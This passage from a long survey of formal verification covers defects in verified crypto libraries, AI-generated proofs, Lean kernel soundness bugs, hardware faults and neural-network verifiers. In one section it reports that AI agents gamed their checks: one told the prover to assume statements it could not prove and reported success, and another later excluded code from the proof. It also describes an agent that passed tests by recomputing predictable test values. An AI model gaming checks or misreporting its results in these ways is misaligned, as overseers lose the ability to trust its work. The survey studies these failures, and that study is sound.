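The other four defects were in specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys. They were a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation, and a false proof about how the program turns data into bytes. The fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, a signature standard. Other proofs took this specification as an axiom, which made them invalid.

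Bhargavan published his statement on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi submitted his first version, which he did not mention. He wrote that verified libraries can have bugs, that not all of libcrux was verified, and that the repository documents which parts are. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified code, one of them his own, and added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also announced that the company had begun rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

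The four mistakes Kobeissi reported in specifications and proofs appear in a major revision from June, so Bhargavan was not responding to them. Bhargavan's statement about verified code might still be true if he meant only the code that runs. But if a specification contains a wrong constant, either the code contains it too, or no proof connects that part of the code to the specification. In both cases, a user of software labelled "verified" would want to know about the mistake.

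The two men agree on the main point more than the title *Verification Theatre* suggests. Both locate most defects outside the proofs and think users need to know what the proofs don't cover. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and thought the important difference between the projects was how they document what they have proved and how they keep checking it.

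Three of these searches sorted their findings finely enough to compare:

| Search | Specification or proof | Model of the machine | Unproved code | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 (crashes left out) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 3 | counted as unproved code | 11 | 2 |
| Libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 37 defects, 26 were in unproved code. These counts do not give a failure rate, because people tend to publish studies of systems where they found defects, and they look hardest where they expect trouble. But CompCert, IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, HACL* and libcrux each had at least one mistake in something users relied on in addition to the proof.

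D is the probability that a proof or anything it relies on is wrong. An engineer who puts D at 1 in 100 for a whole system of this size is being far too optimistic. If D is practically 1, the proof adds nothing to the estimated chance of failure, which then depends only on tests of the complete system. The proof still helps by narrowing down where mistakes are likely. For example, a reviewer of HACL* can spend most of their time on 1,800 lines and the specifications instead of on 135,000 lines.

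### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Until recently, proofs took so much work that only a small part of a system was usually verified. Large language models have begun to change this by taking on the difficult task of writing proofs, which are routine to check. Donaldson describes a model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". The checker rejects wrong proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only some computer time. In his experience, the models of late 2025 were much better than earlier ones. He used one to prove a sizeable theorem in the proof assistant Lean, which he had never used before.

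Most of the available figures come from single cases. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and its annotations in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. An automatic tool, GNATprove, checked the code and annotations. Philipp supervised but wrote no code or proofs. The software grew to 77,700 lines, for which GNATprove proved 49,280 separate statements.

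One part was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof. Philipp spent about six hours on supervision, a roughly fortyfold saving of time, or twentyfold if he counts reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents. He calls this single comparison illustrative only. The proof was also of an easy kind, establishing that the program never overflows a number or reads outside an array, but not that it computes the right result. Only the simpler parts of the collection, such as the AES encryption functions, have proofs of full correctness.

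In mathematics the change has been even faster. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) relays a 21 June post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who runs a project to translate results in number theory into Lean. Tao wrote that AI was completing nearly all of the project's tasks within hours of his setting them. Just a few weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to claim and finish similar tasks.

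In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the translation correct. De Moura, who created Lean, said nobody had expected this to be possible yet. According to later slides from Lean (2026), the theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided that the data fits within the chosen size limit. This guarantee is useful and short to read, but it would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, so the test suite was still needed.

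The journalist Cade Metz reports (in *Cyber Defence*) that several start-ups and AI laboratories want to take hours or days to verify software that would take experts years. But he adds that someone must first write a formal specification for each application, which is harder than in mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries. Donaldson doubts that AI will help as much with fully automatic methods such as model checking, because it cannot reduce the number of states a system can be in. He is more hopeful about using AI to keep proofs up to date. If it can repair a proof whenever the program changes, the person-year that seL4's developers spent on one new feature may no longer be typical.

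### Proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in errors in the statements they prove. In Philipp's FrodoKEM program, an agent wrote the routine that packs a message into a table of numbers to put two bits into each number. That is correct for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove accepted the whole program, and the smallest version passed the official test examples. Only the examples for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

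Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. Strictly, the specification was missing rather than wrong, because no proof about FrodoKEM covered what the routine should compute. His software for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, had a similar defect. The agent had swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys, and every proof still went through because none covered that formula. The two computers could make initial contact, since that step does not use the formula, but OpenSSH, the usual program for such connections, could not read the first encrypted message.

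The agents also found ways to pass the check without completing the proofs. In one early program, an agent could not prove some statements, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. Later the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof, which he could not simply ban because it is sometimes legitimate. A human programmer under pressure might be tempted to do the same, but would seldom work through tens of thousands of statements in one project.

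*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an accidental error in Tao's own project. An AI tool translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean, and AI quickly proved it. But the Lean version treated 3/2 as whole-number division, which gives 1, so the proof was about n instead. As on Hoare's toy machine, the proof was correct only for the computer's version of the arithmetic. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

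*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI writes correct specifications. The researchers took 500 real bug reports with known repairs, wrote a formal specification for each and proved that the known repair met it. They then asked a leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, to repair the bugs. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test still failed on some input the tests did not cover. The model resolved 95 per cent of the reports when given a correct formal specification, up from 85 per cent without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none.

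Only 56 per cent of the model's own specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper also gives failure rates of 92 per cent for unresolved reports and 51 per cent for resolved ones, but these must come from a different count, because they imply that fewer than half of the specifications passed. The auditors were AI models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gain from a correct specification does not depend on them.

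Krentsel and colleagues explain this pattern with a third gap, the evaluation gap, alongside the model gap and the requirement gap. The evaluation gap is open whenever a check accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in a situation the model includes. Tests leave this gap open because they cannot cover every situation. A sound proof closes it but does not narrow the other two.

In one example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. It made the program six times faster, and the program still passed every correctness test, by recalculating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. The written requirements did not say that the program must store the data it is given, and the test data was unlike real data. The program would also have passed formal verification against the same requirements and the same model.

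Krentsel and colleagues go further and argue that, in general, nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People know more about what they want than they can state, and they often discover a requirement only when a program violates it. A company may realise that refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has paid out a large one. Asking people to judge every possible behaviour in advance would require a complete description of the world. A program that predicts their judgements from past ones could match every past judgement and still get the next one wrong.

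The argument is convincing for refunds but weaker for FrodoKEM and SSH. Their published definitions already specified the right output, so someone only had to compare the formal version with them. Philipp's remedy was to have people review the specifications and test the software against programs that other people had written.

A correct formal proof may not verify the argument it accompanies. OpenAI released its AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean that a computer had checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different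 proofs. If so, the computer check does not cover the proof in the paper.

### Soundness errors in Lean

All of this assumes that the proof checker is sound. Lean is designed so that users need to trust only its kernel, a small program that checks every step of every proof (unrelated to an operating system kernel). In 2026 several people found errors in that program. Tao called this the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" (quoted in DeMillo and Lipton, 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise*).

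The first of two emergency repairs came on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found the error with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for that version (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the error to make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. But the program had to run alongside the kernel, where it could already do damage by cruder means. The error did not affect comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

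The error they repaired on 28 July was more serious because it also affected comparator. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' timeline, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published his proof on 25 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it three days later, and the developers had a repair within an hour. Lean's notes for a later version list further soundness errors, some of which also affected comparator unless people used a second checker.

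Lean has several such checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. This is N-version programming again, and the developers expect disagreements between checkers to expose errors. But Nanoda, the best known of the alternatives, had also accepted Kumar's disproof. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program proofs, conclude that the checkers had "shared architectural blind spots".

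The developers' account contradicts this. According to the July notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's error. It had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported and Nanoda's author had just fixed, and Kumar had built a single proof that exploited both. Using independent checkers makes it unlikely that an honest mistake will slip past both, but someone who searches for a flaw in each can still fool them with about twice the work. Given how Philipp's agents treated a weak check, AI provers may sometimes search for such flaws without anyone having intended it.

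DeMillo and Lipton overstate the practical danger that one undetected error could bring down everything built on it, though the danger is real in logic, where any statement follows from a false one. Anyone can run a Lean proof file through a corrected checker, whereas nobody can recheck an aircraft's past calculations after finding a fault in its processor. The developers also described both July errors as openings for deliberate deception, which an ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger. DeMillo and Lipton have a better complaint about the claim on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which is similar to what buyers of VIPER had heard.

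*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, notes that people have also found soundness errors in Isabelle, which he created, and in many other proof assistants. Errors outside the kernel can also cause a proof assistant to accept a false proof. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short "proof" that Lean marked as correct because of such an error. The security company had found the error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

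In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and it showed how much mathematicians can depend on these checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could read it all, and that the non-profit organisation behind Lean declared its "full confidence" in the proof the next day. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had ruled out trusting an unread proof of 20,000 lines. People can still read the checker, as well as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines, and the definitions it uses.

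## Hardware behaviour missing from the proofs, 2014 to 2026

Lean's kernel runs on a physical processor, and so does every program whose proof it has checked. Proofs about software usually model the processor by its instruction set, a published specification of how each instruction changes memory and the registers, which are small data stores inside the processor. seL4's developers explicitly assumed that the hardware follows such a specification. Since 2014, researchers have shown that commercially available computers deviate from their specifications in ways that can harm users even when every program is correct.

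### Memory rows that disturb their neighbours

In the instruction-set model, memory is a table whose entries change only when a program writes to them. Physical main memory, or DRAM, holds each bit as a small electric charge. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes every row of bits many times a second. Opening one row often enough between two refreshes disturbs the rows beside it and flips some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer.

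Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first detailed study of RowHammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that they found such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules made since 2008 by three large manufacturers. The same group's later review, *RowHammer* (2019), states that these errors violate the assumption that access to one address has no unintended effect on data at other addresses.

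Any proof that a program can change only its own memory assumes that reading one memory location does not alter another. On a vulnerable memory module, a program can change another program's data just by reading its own. These bit flips also differ from the physical faults that von Neumann studied. An attacker can cause them on purpose, so a fault rate measured in normal use does not indicate the risk.

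Refreshing the rows more often helps, but it takes time and energy. Manufacturers also built protection into the chips that refreshes rows that seem at risk. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) notes that researchers soon showed that this protection was vulnerable too, and that memory becomes more susceptible as manufacturers pack the cells closer together. Error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a word, but hammering can flip several in the same word.

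A proof could account for Rowhammer by assuming a limit on how often a memory row is opened between refreshes, much as von Neumann assumed a limit on how far a resistor in his circuit drifts. The memory controller would have to enforce the limit, and engineers would have to measure it again for each new type of chip.

### Secrets that leak through timing

An instruction set specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. *Granite* (2026) explains that designers can therefore speed up a processor in any way they like, provided that the registers and memory end up as if it had carried out the instructions one after another.

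Processors use speculative execution to save time. When a program reaches a branch, the processor guesses which path the program will take and carries on working. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the registers and memory match the model. But the discarded work may have brought some data into the cache, which makes later access to that data faster. Someone who measures the difference in access time can learn about information they had no permission to read.

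In January 2018, several groups of researchers disclosed two families of processor data leaks, Spectre and Meltdown. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory to ordinary programs, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre affected processors from all the main manufacturers and exposed data that one program was supposed to keep from another. Both violated the assumption that a program reveals nothing beyond the results in the instruction-set model. The chips still did what their instruction sets required, so a password could leak despite a correct proof of confidentiality based on that model.

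Later that year Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, called for a new contract between hardware and software that would cover timing. Researchers have since written "leakage contracts", which list the events that may affect how long a program takes. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) extended the idea to instructions that the processor starts on a guess and later discards.

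The usual policy for cryptography allows timing to depend on which branches the program takes, which addresses it uses, and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. The programmer must therefore keep secrets from affecting any of the three. For example, a program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first difference takes longer when more of the first letters are right. A constant-time version compares every letter, even after finding a difference. Hardware makers who guarantee that timing depends on nothing else lose some freedom to optimise later chips.

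But the contract is also a model and can be wrong. *Granite* gives the example of HACL*, which assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, although the time varies on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors. Proving that a circuit design satisfies the contract would catch that mistake, but the proof would apply only to that design and cover only the kinds of leak that the contract describes.

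### Processor cores that miscalculate

Most system software also assumes that a processor either computes correctly or visibly stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that this was no longer true of Google's servers. A few cores, the separate processing units on a chip, had passed the factory's tests but occasionally gave wrong answers. The paper called these cores "mercurial". Often the only symptom is the wrong answer itself, a failure known as silent data corruption. The errors can also be tied to particular components within a core, so a small change to a program may make it much less reliable.

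Meta described similar faults in the same year. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retells one case in which a machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, causing a database to lose files. Meta's engineers traced the errors to a single core, which computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156 but handled 1.1⁵² correctly. Debugging such a fault can take months because the logs contain no evidence that the processor is responsible.

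Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, reports that about one in 1,000 processors in large fleets is faulty. It attributes the faults to ageing, small timing differences between chips, and defects that factory tests missed. AI accelerators and graphics processors (GPUs) have the same problem.

The most detailed public measurement of faulty processors comes from Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues tested more than a million of the company's processors over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the manufacturer, which also confirmed every fault they counted. Overall, 3.61 in 10,000 processors were faulty. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and newer designs were no more reliable.

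In about half of the 27 faulty processors studied closely, only one core was defective. In the rest, every core was defective, though some failed far more often than others. The size of the errors depended on the kind of number. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9 per cent of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02 per cent, because most of the flipped bits were among the less significant ones. For 32-bit integers, about 40 per cent of the errors were larger than the correct value itself.

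### Expected faults in a large cluster

Suppose that a company builds a cluster with 100,000 processors of Alibaba's average quality. Multiplying each rate by ten gives the number of faulty ones to expect:

| When the tests found the fault | Per 10,000 processors | Expected among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery from the factory | 0.776 | 7.8 |
| Delivery to the data centre | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Installation before service | 2.306 | 23.1 |
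| Regular tests in service | 0.348 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3.61 | 36.1 |

Testing before service would remove about 33 of the 36 faults. If the remaining faults occur independently, the chance that the cluster has none is e^(−3.48), or 3 per cent. The expected total would be about 1 with the best of the nine designs and 93 with the worst.

Clusters for training AI consist mainly of GPUs, for which no comparable survey exists. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta on training Llama 3 with 16,000 GPUs. Silent data corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 3.5 million GPU hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 35 hours. Six events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true interval could plausibly be anything from 16 hours to four days.

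If each of Meta's GPUs did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for that type, together they did about 3 × 10²⁵ in the 54 days. By von Neumann's standard, the fault rate would have to be well below one in that number, or 3 × 10⁻²⁶ per operation. If each interruption came from one wrong operation, the actual rate was 2 × 10⁻²⁵. That is 5 × 10¹⁵ times lower than the rate for an excellent relay of 1948, but people have used most of the improvement to do longer calculations, and a run of this length still has only one chance in 400 of finishing without a fault.

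The number of wrong operations must have been higher, since a faulty chip can make many errors and some go unnoticed. On Alibaba's faulty processors, just over half of the failing combinations of processor and test program produced more than one error a minute. Von Neumann assumed in his calculation that every part had the same chance of failing, but these errors are concentrated in a few chips. Screening is therefore worthwhile, because removing one chip in several thousand removes most of the errors.

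### Tests that depend on the temperature

Alibaba ran all its tests every three months. Each round took 10.55 hours, or 0.49 per cent of a machine's time. In one part of the fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs had never found a fault. Wang and colleagues designed Farron, a system that gives more time to tests that have found faults before. It shortened a round to 1.02 hours and found more of the known errors on the six faulty processors they tried.

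Many faults appear only under certain conditions. One processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C, which is well within its permitted range, and several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another failed a test only if a different test had run first and heated it. A third appeared more reliable after an update to the test software because the new version ran the same tests more efficiently and produced less heat.

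A processor that passes a test at 50 °C may fail in ordinary use at 70 °C. Long tests at high temperatures would catch more faults, but they would also wear out good processors. Farron instead reduces the workload when a processor gets unusually hot, which keeps the processor within the range where its model is accurate. In simulations, it had to do this for less than a second an hour on average, and the temperature-dependent errors did not appear.

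*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two ways Meta screens its machines. Ripple tests them while they are working, and Fleetscanner tests them while they are out of service. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, tests on working machines would detect 70 per cent of the corruptions within 15 days. Only out-of-service tests find the rest, and each machine undergoes one about every six months, so a fault that the other tests miss could corrupt data for half a year if it develops just after an out-of-service test.

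Google's tool *SiliFuzz* (2021) generates tests automatically and compares their results across many cores on many machines. Its developers distinguish electrical defects, which affect one chip or a few, from logic bugs, which are design faults. The tool works well for electrical defects, but comparing cores of the same design does not reveal logic bugs, so a proof about the circuit design protects better against them.

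### Checksums and repeated calculations

Error-correcting memory does not help if a core gives a wrong sum, because the memory computes its check bits from the sum it receives. Wang and colleagues write that checksum programs often use vector instructions, which work on many numbers at once and are among the processor features most prone to silent errors. One of Alibaba's faulty processors miscalculated checksums, so a storage service repeatedly reported good data as damaged.

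Other checksums can check the calculation itself, particularly the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the computation in AI. For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to (62, 72). Adding the rows of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the second matrix also gives (62, 72). If a faulty core returns 58 instead of 50, the rows of the product add up to (62, 80), and the mismatch reveals the error.

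This adds little computation, because the multiplication needs only one extra row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, that is an increase of 0.02 per cent, plus the additions. But the method applies only to certain calculations, and because of rounding, the totals rarely match exactly even on good hardware. The check must therefore allow for a small difference, so it can miss small errors. Ma and colleagues tried checksummed multiplication on faulty machines and found that it did not detect errors reliably.

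Doing every calculation twice covers much more, but takes about twice the hardware or time. Wang and colleagues consider that overhead too high for all but a few critical programs. The second run should use a different core. On a given faulty processor and test, the same bits tended to flip each time, so the same core may well repeat its error, as the one that gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ would have done.

### Errors during the training of language models

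Training a language model may not need to meet von Neumann's standard. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training text. A slightly wrong step can be harmless because later steps start from wherever it ended.

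Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both. Healthy servers all gave exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the fault. On the worst server, about 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, but on most servers fewer than one in 50,000 were. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large. Yet the error in the whole model's gradient was at most 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's size.

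In training from scratch, the loss on the faulty servers was almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. On most servers they drifted at similar rates, regardless of how often the server made errors. The researchers concluded that the errors only move training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then increases the difference in weights.

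They then trained an existing model further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the errors changed no more answers than shuffling the training data did. The one serious exception was a faulty server's model that scored zero on a set of reading questions, down from 56 per cent before this training, while the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent. Its loss had jumped near the end of training. Similar jumps on two other servers came earlier, and training recovered from them.

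Monitoring also affected how often errors occurred. One server made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but only rarely when they compared them after each part of the calculation. The extra comparisons left the chips less busy, so the more detailed measurements probably understate how often errors occur in normal training.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested which errors do lasting damage by introducing faults into two small language models during training. At 1 per cent of training steps they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers, targeting a different part of the model in each experiment. Faults in the numbers that determine how much attention the model gives each earlier word did the most lasting damage. They hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Faults in most other parts caused bigger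 jumps in the loss, but these faded. Monitoring only for jumps in the loss would therefore miss the most harmful errors.

The damage to gradients depended mainly on how large their values were. A computer stores a fractional number with an exponent, which sets its scale as a power of two. In the 16-bit format common in AI, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. The fourth digit from the left, which represents 16, is 0. If a fault flips it to 1, the gradient becomes 65,536 times too large and may dominate the update. If the program first multiplies all gradients by 65,536, the code becomes 123, or 01111011, and the same flip makes the number 65,536 times too small, which does little harm. Xia and colleagues scale gradients up for this reason. Some danger remains because the first digit is still 0, and flipping it would multiply the number by 2¹²⁸.

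Their full system also repeats the calculations behind the attention and looks for machines whose signals grow unusually compared with the others'. It kept training close to normal on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and increased the running time by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. However, it relies on faults being momentary, so that repeating a calculation gives a different result. Many of Alibaba's faults were lasting defects, which repeating the calculation on the same chip could miss.

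*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a lighter method that repeats the latest training step when it detects an unusual change to the weights. This worked against artificial faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The method does not correct errors that look like normal updates, and one of Ma's servers produced wrong gradients throughout training without any visible effect on the loss.

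Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare group of chips to repeat the work of one other group at each step and compare the gradients. With 1,000 groups, this would need 0.1 per cent more hardware and check each group once every 1,000 steps. It would catch a persistent defect even if the affected chip always made the same mistake, but it could easily miss a group that made errors only occasionally. Google used spare machines similarly when training its Gemini models, and estimated one silent corruption every week or two.

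None of these methods guarantees that the finished weights are the ones the training program and data should have produced. A proof about the trained model does not need that guarantee, because it can start from whatever weights the model has. It still needs an assumption about the chips that will run the model, since a wrong multiplication can change an answer the proof covers.

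## Proving properties of neural networks, 2017 to 2026

A trained neural network is a fixed formula. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, which are set by training rather than by hand, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The formula is as exact as the text of a program, so people can prove theorems about it.

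Such a theorem usually states that for every input in a certain region, the output stays within certain bounds:

> for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Here f is the network, X is the precondition and Y is the postcondition. Researchers study robustness most often. For this property, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount at any pixel, and Y requires the network to put all of them in the same class as the photograph. Testing cannot cover every image in X because there are too many. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may go up or down by one step of brightness or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images.

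### Intervals and cases

A tiny network shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, and one output:

> y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose y must never be negative. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the range of each quantity through the network. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −1 and 2, which leaves open whether y can be negative. In fact y cannot be −1, because the first term is 0 only if a = 0 and the second is 1 only if a = 1. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this value out because it does not record that both terms use the same a.

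Splitting the problem into two cases proves that y cannot be negative. If a is at least b, the second term is a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If a is less than b, the second term is 0, so y = a + b.

The leading tools combine the two methods. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which preserve some of the connection between terms. For example, ReLU(a − b) is at most (a − b + 1)/2, so y is at least a/2 + 3b/2 − 1/2, and therefore at least −1/2. This bound is tighter than −1 but still doesn't prove the property, so the tool splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there, and stops if it finds an input that violates the property. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish complete methods, which run until they reach a definite answer, from incomplete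 ones, which handle large networks better but may report a violation that does not exist.

### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units can have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The first ReLU in the example needed no split because a + b is never negative.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would also solve thousands of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

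The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that do this, using building blocks adapted from the Reluplex paper. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true, such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of one such unit per clause is 0 only if every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1, such as one half, could also make the sum 0 without solving the puzzle, but the expression ReLU(p) − 2 × ReLU(p − ½) detects them, because it is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that no permitted input makes the sum and all such expressions 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

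Like the halting problem, this result concerns a method that must work in every case, so it does not rule out proofs about particular networks. The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. Another set of tests in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more units that can switch between the two cases, which makes the same property harder to prove.

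### What verifiers can handle

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the networks, with figures from Ladner's report and from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
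|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Rephrased sentences stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice satisfies ten stated rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Class stays the same after changes of 1/255 per value |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance to a car matches the requested one |
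| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Class stays the same after changes to one pixel, several or all |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is an improvement on 2017, when some of the aircraft problems took days or never finished. Each aircraft problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

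However, the percentage depends on which problems people submit. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46 per cent of them. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate difficulty either. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, so a tool can divide up the range of inputs instead of the cases inside the network. Some problems for VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change.

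Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Dolcetti and colleagues note that they can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 200 billion would be about 1,400 times the size of VGGNet16. Language models are also transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified one of the standard operations to make them easier to verify. A model with 200 billion parameters would be more than 2 million times the size of these vision transformers.

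Making a network easy to verify can make it less accurate. For one set of 2026 problems, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with a method that favours provable robustness. For changes of up to 8/255 (about 3 per cent of the brightness range), one of them classified 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35 per cent. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures for the same design were 84 and 66 per cent. Across his six networks, about 5 per cent of the 60,000 attempted proofs had no result after 1,000 seconds.

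The verifiers are part of the trusted base, and their results are sometimes wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. An unfinished tool with a last-minute bug did so 955 times. The other seven did so 180 times in total, including once by the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. If such a report is false, the organisers usually notice only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the true number of wrong answers may be higher.

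Vibecheck, which came second, had none that the organisers detected. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

### Numbers that round

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore gives 10⁸ again, and

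> (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

The sum gives the correct answer, 1, when computed in another order, as (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1. Bentley's binary search has the same kind of gap between the formal model and the machine's arithmetic.

Ordinary networks have weights much smaller than 10⁸, so their floating-point errors are usually tiny, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to refute a verifier's results. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be complete, and then attacked each network in three steps.

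1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust for it. Reducing the brightness by less than another ten-millionth would have changed the result.
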